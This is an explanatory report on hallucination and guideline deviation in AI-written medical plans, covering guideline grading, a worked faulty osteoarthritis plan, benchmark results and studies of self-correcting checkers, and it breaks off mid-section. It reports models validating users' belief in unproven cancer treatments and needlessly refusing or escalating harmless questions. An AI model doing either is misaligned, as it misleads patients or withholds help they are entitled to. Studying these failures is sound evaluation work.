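# Hallucination and guideline deviation in AI-written medical plans, and the evidence for checking plans against clinical guidelines

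## What a medical plan, a clinical guideline and a checker are

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write medical plans. A medical plan is the part of a clinical text that sets out what to do next for a patient: treatment and doses, tests, referral and follow-up. AI-written plans may be too vague to act on, contain false statements, or conflict with clinical guidelines (the recommendations that professional bodies publish for a condition) or with the law on medicines. One proposed remedy is a checker, which is a language model or an ordinary program that reviews the finished plan, flags statements that look wrong and returns the plan for correction. The model that wrote the plan is called the generator, and in some designs it is also the checker.

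### From patient record to plan

Doctors often write up a visit as a four-part SOAP note. "Subjective" holds what the patient reports, such as pain on the stairs. "Objective" holds what the clinician measures or finds on examination, such as a blood test result. The assessment is the clinician's judgement of what is wrong, and the plan follows from it. The plan can be long even for a common complaint such as osteoarthritis, a disease in which joints gradually lose cartilage and become painful and stiff. The *2019 American College of Rheumatology/Arthritis Foundation Guideline for the Management of Osteoarthritis* (Kolasinski, Neogi and colleagues, 2020) lists education, behavioural and psychosocial support, physical measures such as exercise and braces, and medicines given as creams, tablets and joint injections.

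A language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking a likely continuation of everything before it. To get a plan, someone gives the model the patient's record and an instruction to write one. In the simplest set-up, the model receives only these two inputs and doesn't look up a guideline. Its training text may well have included guidelines, but along with textbooks, web forums and older versions of the same guidelines.

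Hsu, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *MEDPLAN*, built a two-step system that follows the order of the SOAP note. The first model writes an assessment from the subjective and objective parts of the current visit, up to 20 of the patient's earlier notes, and ten notes from similar patients. A second model then writes the plan from the assessment and the same material, but with a new set of similar cases. The team trained both models to write text close to what doctors at one hospital had written in their notes. A model trained this way imitates those doctors' plans, including any that departed from a guideline.

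### What a guideline recommendation contains

Guidelines are systematically developed recommendations about appropriate care in specific clinical circumstances. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* explains that each recommendation generally comes with two ratings, one for its strength and one for the certainty of the evidence behind it. Many guideline bodies assign both ratings using a scheme called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

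GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* defines high certainty to mean that the raters are very confident that a treatment's true effect lies close to the estimate from the studies, and very low certainty to mean that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from that estimate. Certainty is a continuum, so the borders between levels are somewhat arbitrary.

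A recommendation is either strong or conditional (some bodies prefer "weak"). *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for cases where the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and uses conditional recommendations when the balance is less clear. According to its summary points, high or moderate certainty of evidence typically supports a strong recommendation, while low or very low certainty leads to a conditional one.

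The difference between strong and conditional recommendations matters when checking a plan by machine. According to Kolasinski and colleagues, a strong recommendation suits all or almost all patients. A conditional one is a course that most informed patients would choose but some would not, so the doctor has to discuss it with the patient. A plan that leaves out a conditional treatment may reflect the outcome of that discussion.

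Their guideline's recommendation on balance exercises shows all the parts. Its strength is conditional and the quality of its evidence is low. No trial had yet tested whether the exercises prevent falls in people with osteoarthritis. The recommendation covers the knee and hip but not the hand. The whole guideline also applies only to patients with no contraindication, meaning no medical reason to avoid the treatment, but the individual recommendations don't repeat this condition. Clinicians should check for problems such as kidney disease, heart failure and a risk of stomach bleeding before settling the plan.

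That general condition is easy to leave out. The same guideline strongly recommends oral NSAIDs (nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen and naproxen). Copying that recommendation into a database without the paragraph about contraindications turns sound advice into bad advice for a patient with failing kidneys.

NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, is the main publisher of guidelines in England. The verb in a NICE recommendation shows how strong the recommendation is. For example, NICE tells clinicians to "offer" an NSAID cream or gel for osteoarthritis of the knee but only to "consider" one for other joints. A program that compares plans with this text has to treat those two verbs as different instructions.

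### Why guidelines change, and why they disagree

Guidelines are usually updated because new studies have come out. The literature search for the American College of Rheumatology guideline ended on 1 August 2018, so no later trial influenced it. In July 2026 the Defense Health Agency's *Recommendations for hip and knee osteoarthritis* (2026) announced a new edition of the joint guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense. The new edition replaces the 2020 one and has 11 new recommendations.

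Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) shows how much a guideline revision can change. NICE meant to revise its drug advice on osteoarthritis in 2014 but postponed the revision because, it said, the British medicines regulator was about to review several drugs, including paracetamol. In October 2022, NICE replaced the 2014 guideline with *Osteoarthritis in over 16s* (2022), under which clinicians should not routinely offer paracetamol. MIMS's *Topical first, opioids never*, a medical trade press article, calls this a significant departure from earlier guidance. A plan with daily paracetamol that agreed with NICE in September 2022 therefore conflicted with it by November. A language model trained on text from before and after the revision has both pieces of advice in its training data.

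Guidelines from the same country and year can also conflict. In 2020, Kolasinski and colleagues conditionally recommended tramadol, an opioid painkiller. The American Veterans Affairs and Defense guideline from the same year, as reproduced in Guideline Central's *Non-Surgical Management of Hip & Knee Osteoarthritis*, makes a weak recommendation against starting opioids, including tramadol. A tramadol prescription therefore passes a check against the first American guideline and fails against the second, so a claim that a plan "follows the guidelines" means little without the guideline's name and date.

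### One draft plan with four faults

Take an invented patient in England, a woman of 70 with osteoarthritis of the knee. She weighs 85 kg and is overweight. She also has chronic kidney disease, with an eGFR of 28. (The eGFR is an estimate, from a blood test, of how well the kidneys filter; above 90 is normal.) Her record mentions no earlier treatment for the knee. A model writes this draft:

- Advise her to keep active and look after her joints.
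- Refer to the weight-management clinic; aim to lose 5 kg in six months.
- The diclofenac gel she used last year did not help.
- Start naproxen tablets, 500 mg twice a day.
- Co-proxamol, two tablets, on bad days only.
- Review in four weeks.

The weight-loss referral and the review are sound. Each of the other lines has a fault of a different kind.

"Keep active and look after her joints" is generic advice, which may be true but is not specific to the patient or is too vague to act on. Kolasinski and colleagues note that patients probably benefit more from exercise advice that is as specific as possible than from encouragement alone. Hsu and colleagues describe a more extreme example, in which a model wrote only "Keep current Rx" (prescriptions) for a patient with high cholesterol, high blood pressure and pre-diabetes. They attribute generic plans to systems that leave out the patient's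 history.

The draft's mention of diclofenac gel, which she never had, is a hallucination, meaning a statement by a model that is false or that no source supports, written as if it were fact. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more widely, for any misleading medical content from a model, which would cover most of the bad lines in the draft. The narrower meaning is more useful here because catching different faults takes different evidence. To find the invented gel, a checker needs the patient's record, because guideline text can't show whether she had it.

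The draft's naproxen recommendation is a guideline deviation, which is a recommendation that conflicts with the applicable guideline or leaves out part of its advice. NICE's *Visual summary on the management of osteoarthritis* advises clinicians to consider an oral NSAID only if creams and gels are ineffective or unsuitable, and to offer a stomach-protecting drug with it. The draft conflicts with this advice by recommending tablets before a gel, and it leaves out the stomach-protecting drug. The patient's kidney function is a further concern, because MIMS urges caution with all NSAIDs when the eGFR is below 30. Replacing the tablets with a gel would bring the recommendation closer to NICE's advice on knees, but would still leave open whether this patient should have the gel.

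The two faults also interact, because the invented history makes the naproxen line look far more reasonable. If the gel really had failed, an oral NSAID would be the next thing for the doctor to consider.

Recommending co-proxamol is a regulatory deviation, meaning that it breaks a legal limit. The tablets combine paracetamol with a weak opioid and have had no UK licence since the end of 2007. NICE's summary allows paracetamol and weak opioids when the patient uses them infrequently for short-term relief, and "on bad days only" fits that exception fairly well. A checker that compares the plan only with the guideline could therefore miss the error. To catch it, the checker would also need the regulator's list of licensed medicines.

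Doctors also have much more freedom to depart from a guideline than from the law on medicines. A doctor with a good reason can depart from a guideline and record why. Jess Edison, a rheumatologist who helped lead the 2026 Veterans Affairs and Defense guideline, told the Defense Health Agency that guidelines "do not dictate what clinicians must do".

### Three kinds of checker

In self-reflection, the model that wrote the plan is told to criticise and revise it, with or without outside text to check against. In another design, a second model checks the plan against passages from the guideline, often after the plan has been split into single statements that the model checks separately (claim-level checking). A rule-based checker is a program with fixed conditions, such as "if the eGFR is below 30 and the plan contains an NSAID, flag it", and it always gives the same result for the same input.

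Any of these checkers can run inside a correction loop. The generator rewrites the flagged statements and the checker reviews the new version, until it flags nothing or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. A plan that ends the loop without flags can still contain errors that the checker lacked the information to detect, so the diclofenac gel would stay in the plan if the checker never had the patient's record.

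A model that checks against a guideline usually gets only parts of it, because guidelines are long. Retrieval finds the relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to the model. Hsu and colleagues use retrieval in MEDPLAN to find similar patients, and the same method works on guideline text. The program searches both for passages that share words with the query and for passages close to it in meaning. To measure closeness in meaning, a separate model turns every passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. In MEDPLAN this search yields 80 candidates. A slower and more accurate model then scores each candidate together with the query, and the top ten go to the model that does the writing.

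To check the line "start naproxen tablets", the checker must find NICE's advice on oral NSAIDs. That passage does not contain the word "naproxen", so a search for shared words may well miss it. A search by meaning is more likely to find it, but can also return similar text that is wrong for this plan, such as the recommendation on gels for other joints, or the 2014 edition if someone left it in the collection. The checker would then be comparing the plan with the wrong text, even if it made the comparison correctly.

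### Counting a checker's hits and misses

Researchers measure plans and checkers differently. For plans, they use guideline agreement, or concordance, which is the share of a plan's recommendations that judges consider a match for the guideline. This measure would exclude the line about the diclofenac gel because it recommends nothing.

Precision and recall describe the checker. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the real errors that it flags:

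precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all real errors

Suppose a checker flags the naproxen, the co-proxamol and the weight-loss referral in the draft plan. The referral was fine, so two of the three flags are correct and precision is 67%. The plan has four real errors, and the checker missed two of them, the vague advice and the invented gel, so recall is 50%. If it had flagged only the co-proxamol, precision would be 100% and recall 25%. Flagging all six lines would raise recall to 100%, but the checker would be useless because the doctor would still have to go through the whole plan.

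Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound statements. In a set of 200 statements, half of them wrong, it would produce 80 correct flags and 10 false alarms, a precision of 89%. If a better generator made only 10 errors in 200 statements, the same checker would catch 8 of them and raise 19 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 30%, and 19 of its 27 flags would waste the doctor's time. A test on plans full of planted errors therefore overstates how trustworthy a checker's flags would be in a clinic where most statements are sound.

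## How AI-written plans go wrong

A checker's precision depends on how many errors the plans contain, and published studies don't give a single error rate. Researchers have counted hallucinated sentences, bad answers and missed recommendations, mostly in the output of models that have since been replaced. The results range from about one in 70 sentences hallucinated to more than three in four recommendations missed. Much of that spread arises because generic advice, hallucination and guideline deviation have different causes and need different tests.

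### Generic advice

A model may write a generic plan because it wasn't given the patient's history, or because it didn't use the history it had. Hsu and colleagues say earlier systems lacked this history, went from clinical data to a plan in a single step, and didn't clearly separate what the patient reports from what the clinician measures. They built MEDPLAN to fix all three problems, then tested it with various parts removed, which gives some idea of how much each part matters.

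The test patients had all visited one Taiwanese hospital at least three times. The model wrote a plan for the latest visit, and a program compared its wording with the plan in the doctor's own note. One score, METEOR, runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for shared words, including synonyms. After training on the hospital's notes, the best of the three small medical models scored 0.197 without the patient's history. Adding that history raised the score to 0.483, and adding notes from similar patients raised it to 0.511. Writing an assessment before the plan brought it to 0.521. Writing the plan in a single pass, which Hsu and colleagues criticise, therefore lowered the METEOR score much less than leaving out the patient's history.

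Word overlap is a crude measure. A returning patient's plan probably repeats much of the previous one, so a model that sees the old notes can score well by copying. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored only 0.166 with the patient's history, most likely because nobody had trained it to write in that hospital's shorthand. Overlap also doesn't show whether a plan is right. For the patient whose baseline plan was only "Keep current Rx", the full system proposed cardiac catheterisation (threading a tube into the heart), two named drugs, exercise and diet control. That plan is more specific, but the score doesn't measure whether the patient needed an invasive test.

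Supplying the record doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from four online medical communities where verified doctors reply. A language model turned each doctor's reply into a checklist of about six yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights reward points the answer should cover, and negative weights punish errors, such as suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. The score for a case is then:

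score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

Scores below zero count as zero. If a case has two positive criteria worth 10 and 5 and one error with a penalty of −10, an answer that meets both criteria but also makes the error scores (10 + 5 − 10) ÷ 15, or 33%.

The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 39.2%, though a good part of the shortfall comes from leaving out things that one particular doctor mentioned. GPT-5.2 failed 37.5% of the accuracy criteria and 49.6% of the completeness criteria. Even the top models often gave advice without first asking for information missing from the question.

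The team had GPT-4.1 describe what went wrong in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models, then grouped the descriptions into seven causes of failure.

| Cause | What the model does | GPT-5.2 | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of context | Ignores the patient's history, test results or contraindications and gives a template answer | 35% | 35–48% |
| Rigid use of guidelines | Applies a guideline too broadly for this patient | 28% | 22–32% |
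| Weak reasoning | Fails to combine the findings into a coherent diagnosis or plan | 13% | 7–36% |
| Misread request | Answers a different question or ignores an instruction | 0% | 0–12% |
| Knowledge gaps | States wrong or outdated medical facts | 8% | 0–17% |
| Excess caution | Refuses a harmless question or sends a minor problem to the emergency department | 8% | 0–8% |
| Hallucination and moderation errors | Invents facts or citations, or blocks a legitimate discussion | 0% | 0–6% |

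The most common error for every model is neglect of context, which means giving generic advice. Rigid use of guidelines is harder for a checker to catch, because the plan agrees with the guideline text but is wrong for the patient. For example, a plan might follow a guideline by recommending oral NSAIDs for a 70-year-old with failing kidneys.

The table shows almost no hallucinations, partly because the team classed statements of wrong medical fact as "knowledge gaps". Many of these would count as hallucinations in the sense used here. The team also looked only at the lowest-scoring cases. This could miss answers that cover the doctor's points and then invent something not on the checklist, because the invention loses no marks.

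The percentages are rough. Two physicians checked a sample of the cases, criteria and grades, but not GPT-4.1's explanations of the failures. The same mistake can easily count as both neglecting a contraindication and applying a guideline too rigidly. The percentages add up to well over 100 for two of the six models (123 for GPT-OSS 120B and 133 for Qwen3-14B), so either some cases have several labels or the table contains an error.

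Models seem to share many blind spots, which is a problem for a design in which one model checks another. Yan and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.24 between two models' worst-100 lists, measured as the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on either. At that overlap, two lists of 100 share about 39 cases, when chance alone would give about four. Yan and colleagues consider this overlap low and argue that the models fail on different cases.

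### Hallucinated facts

Hallucinations can be most clearly measured in summaries, because each summary can be checked against its source. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations. GPT-4 wrote a clinical note from each transcript under 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

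Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. The doctors also found that the notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 16.7%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. On average, there was roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three.

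These averages mix good set-ups with bad ones. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those facts. That set-up produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, nearly a third of the study's total. The two best set-ups produced one and two major hallucinations. The set-up with one still had ten major omissions, while the set-up with two had none. Part of the improvement came from simple changes to the prompt, such as telling the model to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't mention something.

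Hallucinations, at least, appear to cluster in the plan. The paper reports that major hallucinations were most common there (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). It is unclear what these are percentages of, since the three worst sections add up to only 37%. Without the number of sentences in each section, we also can't tell whether a sentence in the plan is more likely to contain a major hallucination than one elsewhere, or whether plans are just long.

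By contrast, about 55% of major omissions concerned the patient's current problems, and only 10% fell under information and plan. A checker that reads only the plan would therefore miss most of them, even though some may be the reason the plan is wrong.

The most worrying errors in the plan sections were negations, where the note contradicts what someone said in the consultation. They made up 30% of all hallucinations. A colleague who reads only the note cannot tell that it contradicts the consultation.

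Unlike a summariser, which only has to report the plan the doctor stated aloud, a model that composes a plan has to work out what should happen next, and errors of reasoning become more prominent. In a later version of their paper, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks, counting faulty logic as well as false facts as hallucination. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. In the GPT-4 summaries, only 10% of hallucinations concerned causes.

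A trade press article, *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, describes an error about the order of events. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs. Given a short patient history that included both, AI models attributed the cough to the drug, although the timeline in the prompt ruled it out. Checking that the cause came before the effect would have prevented the error, and required no rare knowledge. Looking up the facts wouldn't have helped, because a reference book would confirm that ACE inhibitors cause coughs and make a plan to stop the drug look well supported.

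In Kim and colleagues' tests, models with special medical training did worse than general-purpose models. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 51.3% for the four medical models and 76.6% for the seven general-purpose ones. The comparison is small, and the models differ in size as well as training. MedGemma, one of the medical models, is far smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top-scoring general-purpose model. Yan and colleagues found a similar gap and think size probably explains it. Medical training may still help a model of a given size, but it does not prevent hallucination.

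Telling a model to reason step by step before answering helped much more reliably. It reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of Kim and colleagues' comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to over 97%. This seems to conflict with the very poor results when GPT-4 listed facts before writing the note. The reason may be that only the extracted facts went on to the second step in that experiment, so anything lost or garbled in the first step couldn't be recovered. A model that reasons step by step in a single answer still has access to the original text.

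### Guideline deviation

Early tests of whether AI treatment advice matched guidelines focused on cancer, where guidelines detail the options for each type and stage. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how to treat 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer, each worded four ways. Oncologists compared the 104 answers with the 2021 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. The comparison used the 2021 edition because the model's training data ended in September of that year.

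All 102 answers that recommended a treatment included at least one that the guidelines supported, but 35 of them (34.3%) also included at least one that the guidelines did not support. Chen and colleagues point out that even experts find it hard to spot a wrong treatment among right ones. In 13 answers, the oncologists found treatments that were not part of any recommended approach. Chen and colleagues call these hallucinations, but many of them, such as local treatment for cancer that had already spread, would count as guideline deviations in this report.

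GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and a question about 26 diagnoses is a narrow test. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test and covers every specialty. The team collected 3,418 guidelines published since 2015 by bodies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and had a language model write a conversation for each one, in which a clinician applies the recommendation.

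Eight models then took two tests on every conversation. In the first, the model read a conversation containing the advice and had to identify the recommendation and give the title of the guideline it came from. In the second, the conversation ended just before the clinician's advice, and the model had to write the next turn. Another language model judged whether that turn was consistent with the recommendation. The last column below shows the second test's results for 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, where a mistake or delay could cause severe harm or death within hours to days.

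| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation | Followed it when safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
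| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Tan and colleagues attribute the gap between identifying guidelines and following them to difficulty applying known guidelines, which is part of the explanation.

Identifying recommendations is much easier than following them, because in the identification test the advice is already on the page and the model only has to recognise it. Llama 3 8B identified about as many recommendations as GPT-5 but followed about a third as many, so identification is a poor predictor of what a model will recommend unprompted.

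A reply could also fail the second test without dangerously contradicting the guideline. It would probably fail if it asked one more question or suggested another sensible step first. The judge could also be too generous. One guideline recommends the drug tebentafusp for a rare eye cancer, and GPT-4o passed with the generic advice that "newer therapies, like immunotherapy" might be an option. Overall, the judge agreed substantially with clinicians. A panel of 56 found nearly all the conversations suitable for the test, but gave more than half only a middling mark for clinical realism.

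In the column on naming guidelines, even GPT-5 gave the right title less than a third of the time. So when a plan cites a guideline from the model's memory, the citation is weak evidence that the guideline contains the advice, or even that it exists.

Newer models do better, at least on simple questions. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force listed on its website in May 2025. Each question came from a simulated user in the relevant group, such as a 70-year-old former smoker asking about a screening test. In the 2025 round, the best of 28 models agreed with the task force 66.9% of the time. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 87.8% and GPT-5.5 reached 81.3%. Three older models scored about the same in both rounds, so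 the test hadn't become easier.

About three quarters of all mismatches fall on grade I, which the task force gives to preventive measures with too little evidence to judge. It grades other measures A or B (recommended), C (for selected patients) or D (recommended against). Across the ten models of the 2026 round, agreement was 93.3% for grade A and 82.7% for grade D, but only 40.7% for grade I, which covers 58 of the 142 recommendations. The three-quarters figure is calculated from the agreement rates and the number of recommendations in each grade.

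Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute the mismatches mainly to hedging. In the 2026 round, 84.7% of answers equivocated or sent the user elsewhere for more information. "Discuss it with your doctor" fits a grade C recommendation, which is why agreement there was 94.9%, but a user given that advice wouldn't learn when the evidence is insufficient. When the researchers asked for a letter grade, which left no room to hedge, the best model matched the task force on 134 of 142, so it could evidently reproduce the recommendations. In a medical plan, a hedge like this would be closer to generic advice than to a deviation.

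The 88% may not apply to medical plans, for two reasons. The simulated user names the test or treatment and asks whether to have it, whereas a model writing a plan has to identify it unprompted. Preventive medicine was also the specialty in which the models in Tan and colleagues' study followed guidelines best. The grades themselves may also be wrong. GPT-4.1 mini judged every answer twice, and the high agreement between the two runs shows only that it was consistent.

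### What pushes an answer off the guideline

Outdated training data may be one cause of poor plans, but its measured effect is small. Yan and colleagues found that 32 of the 38 models they tested scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended, with the largest drop about four points. They also gave six models access to retrieved medical texts and tested them on cases from January 2026. GLM-4.5 improved from 16.2% to 20.5%, while GPT-5.2, the strongest model, improved only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Either outdated or missing knowledge explained little of GPT-5.2's failure, or retrieval didn't find the right texts.

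Averages like these probably understate how often models fail on recommendations that have changed. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed guidelines published after its release. One reason it could do so was that new editions keep much of the old advice. The US recommendation of a yearly flu vaccine, for example, stayed the same from one season's guideline to the next. A model with old training data gets all such recommendations right but fails on the few that changed, such as NICE's reversed advice on paracetamol, or on a drug that has since lost its licence. These failures will barely lower its score on a benchmark made up mostly of stable recommendations.

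The wording of the request also matters. When Chen and colleagues added "according to NCCN" to their question, 5 of 26 answers mixed supported and unsupported treatments, compared with 8 to 11 for the other wordings. All four wordings got the same scores for only 9 of the 26 diagnoses. In the preventive-care study, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the best agreement from 87.8% to 96.0%, but prompts with worked examples lowered it slightly.

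A user's beliefs can also lead a model to depart from the evidence. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models, 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 unproven ones, such as laetrile and colloidal silver. Each simulated user asked five fixed questions about one treatment, which the user either favoured or doubted. The two versions differed only in a few key words, such as "effective" and "ineffective". Users who favoured an unproven treatment or doubted a standard one therefore held beliefs that contradicted the evidence.

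The share of unsafe conversations rose from 5.1% when the user's belief fitted the evidence to 14.4% when it conflicted with the evidence. The effect was clearest for unproven treatments, where the rate was 1.6% when the user was doubtful and 15.4% when the user was keen. Rates also varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two others each had one unsafe conversation in about 120, while a small DeepSeek model had 14 in 38.

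The near-tripling is limited evidence about medical plans. The last of the five questions asked the model to write promotional content for a blog, and 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure involved such content. A system that writes medical plans will rarely get that request. The score for factual accuracy, which is more relevant to a plan, fell only from 2.80 to 2.68 out of 3.

Still, the patient's beliefs reach a plan-writing model because doctors record them in the "subjective" part of a SOAP note. If a doctor writes that the patient is convinced chemotherapy does more harm than good, the note contains the same kind of cue as Kouzy and colleagues' questions. The true rates of unsafe answers may also be higher than the published ones, because the automated judge, GPT-5 mini, put 61 of 88 pilot conversations in the safest category, compared with only 42 for the human annotators.

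## Why a second look is proposed, and what a model gains from reviewing its own plan

Some of these errors look easy to catch on a second reading. A doctor who reread the draft for the 70-year-old with osteoarthritis would probably question giving naproxen to a patient with an eGFR of 28. It is less clear that a model would do the same.

### The case for a second pass

The argument for adding a checker rests on five claims:

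1. A model that writes a plan in one pass never tests the result.
2. Judging a recommendation that is already on the page is easier than producing it.
3. A guideline is an explicit text outside the model, so a checker can compare the plan with something other than the model's memory.
4. Replacing an old guideline with a new one doesn't require retraining the model.
5. A checker's verdicts leave a record that a doctor can inspect.

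The claims about outside text, updating and records are largely true, but they apply just as well to a generator that is given the guideline. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that talks with patients and plans their care, works this way. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) point out that a clinic could easily replace AMIE's British guidelines with those of the World Health Organization. AMIE also leaves a record by attaching guideline citations to the items in its plans, but the record has gaps. In the paper's example plan, four of the 14 items have no citation, including paracetamol for a headache.

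The case for a separate second pass therefore depends mostly on the first two claims. *TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the first, blaming rough and unsafe plans on "one-shot output without explicit verification". That was a fair description of older models. Newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer, and this often includes a check, but a weak one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight such models on five sets of maths problems. The models spent 17–48% of their text re-examining an answer they had already reached. Over 90% of these re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

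Tan and colleagues' benchmark gives some support to the claim that judging is easier, since models identified recommendations far more often than they followed them. However, the advice shown to the models always came from the guideline, so the benchmark did not test whether they could notice wrong advice, as a checker must.

The main objection is that a model reviewing its own plan has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote the plan. If it treated co-proxamol as a licensed drug the first time, it will probably do so again.

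### How a self-reflection loop works

After drafting a plan, the model scores it, either with one number or on several criteria such as completeness and safety, and writes a critique explaining the score. It then uses the critique to revise the plan. Besides the usual stopping points, the correction loop can end when the score reaches a threshold, so a model that overrates its own plans will stop too early.

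In the osteoarthritis draft, the model could flag "keep active and look after her joints" without any outside text, because the line is obviously vague. It might also recall that NSAIDs are risky in kidney disease.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, built an early medical version of self-review. Their system answered medical questions rather than writing plans, and it used no outside text. The model first wrote down background knowledge about the question. If this background scored too low for factuality, the model received the score and an instruction to improve the text. The model then wrote an answer from the background and, in a second loop, revised the answer until it was consistent enough with the background. Finally, the system checked whether the answer addressed the question. If it didn't, the model started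 again from the beginning.

The weak part is the factuality score:

score = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(last word)

Each P is the probability that a language model assigns to a word (strictly, a piece of a word), given the question, some worked examples and the preceding words. The score measures how predictable the text is, so a common misconception could score higher than an unfamiliar truth. With the formula as written, longer texts also tend to score lower, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

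Even so, the method helped a little. Paid raters checked the answers to one set of research questions sentence by sentence. The share of sentences that were false or impossible to verify fell by about a fifth for ChatGPT, from 8.06% to 6.33%, and by about a seventh for Vicuna, a small open model, from 8.69% to 7.38%.

An automatic test suggests that the improvement came from revising. It scored answers from −1 (contradicts the reference text) to 1 (agrees with it). Vicuna scored 0.47 when it answered directly, 0.45 when it wrote background knowledge first but revised nothing, and 0.64 with the full method. When the instruction was only "please refine", without naming the quality to improve, it scored 0.49, barely higher than when it answered directly.

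### What reflection gains without outside text

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) reports a cleaner test of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model answered multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning, then reviewed that reasoning up to ten times.

| Question set | Questions | First answer correct | Correct after reflection |
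|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8% | 69.0% |

This amounts to about 13 more correct answers on MedQA, two fewer on HeadQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA, a net gain of roughly two across 2,017 questions. Extra rounds of reflection didn't reliably help.

GPT-4o approved its first answer at once in over 85% of cases on every set. This is reasonable on the two exams, where most first answers were right. On PubMedQA, 29% of first answers were wrong but GPT-4o questioned fewer than 15%, so it must have approved at least about half of its wrong answers.

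Finding an error and fixing it also seem to be separate skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Both models corrected fewer errors when given their own guesses about where the error was, perhaps because those guesses were often wrong. The strongest model in the study, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. The few errors a strong model makes are likely to be the hard ones, so this low rate isn't necessarily a defect.

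The same study had one much better result, with repeated reflection raising the Claude model's correction rate to 60.8%. This rate counts only wrong answers that were corrected, so it leaves out any right answers that the extra rounds made wrong.

One explanation for these failures is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the share of the model's success that disappears when the error is its own:

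blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

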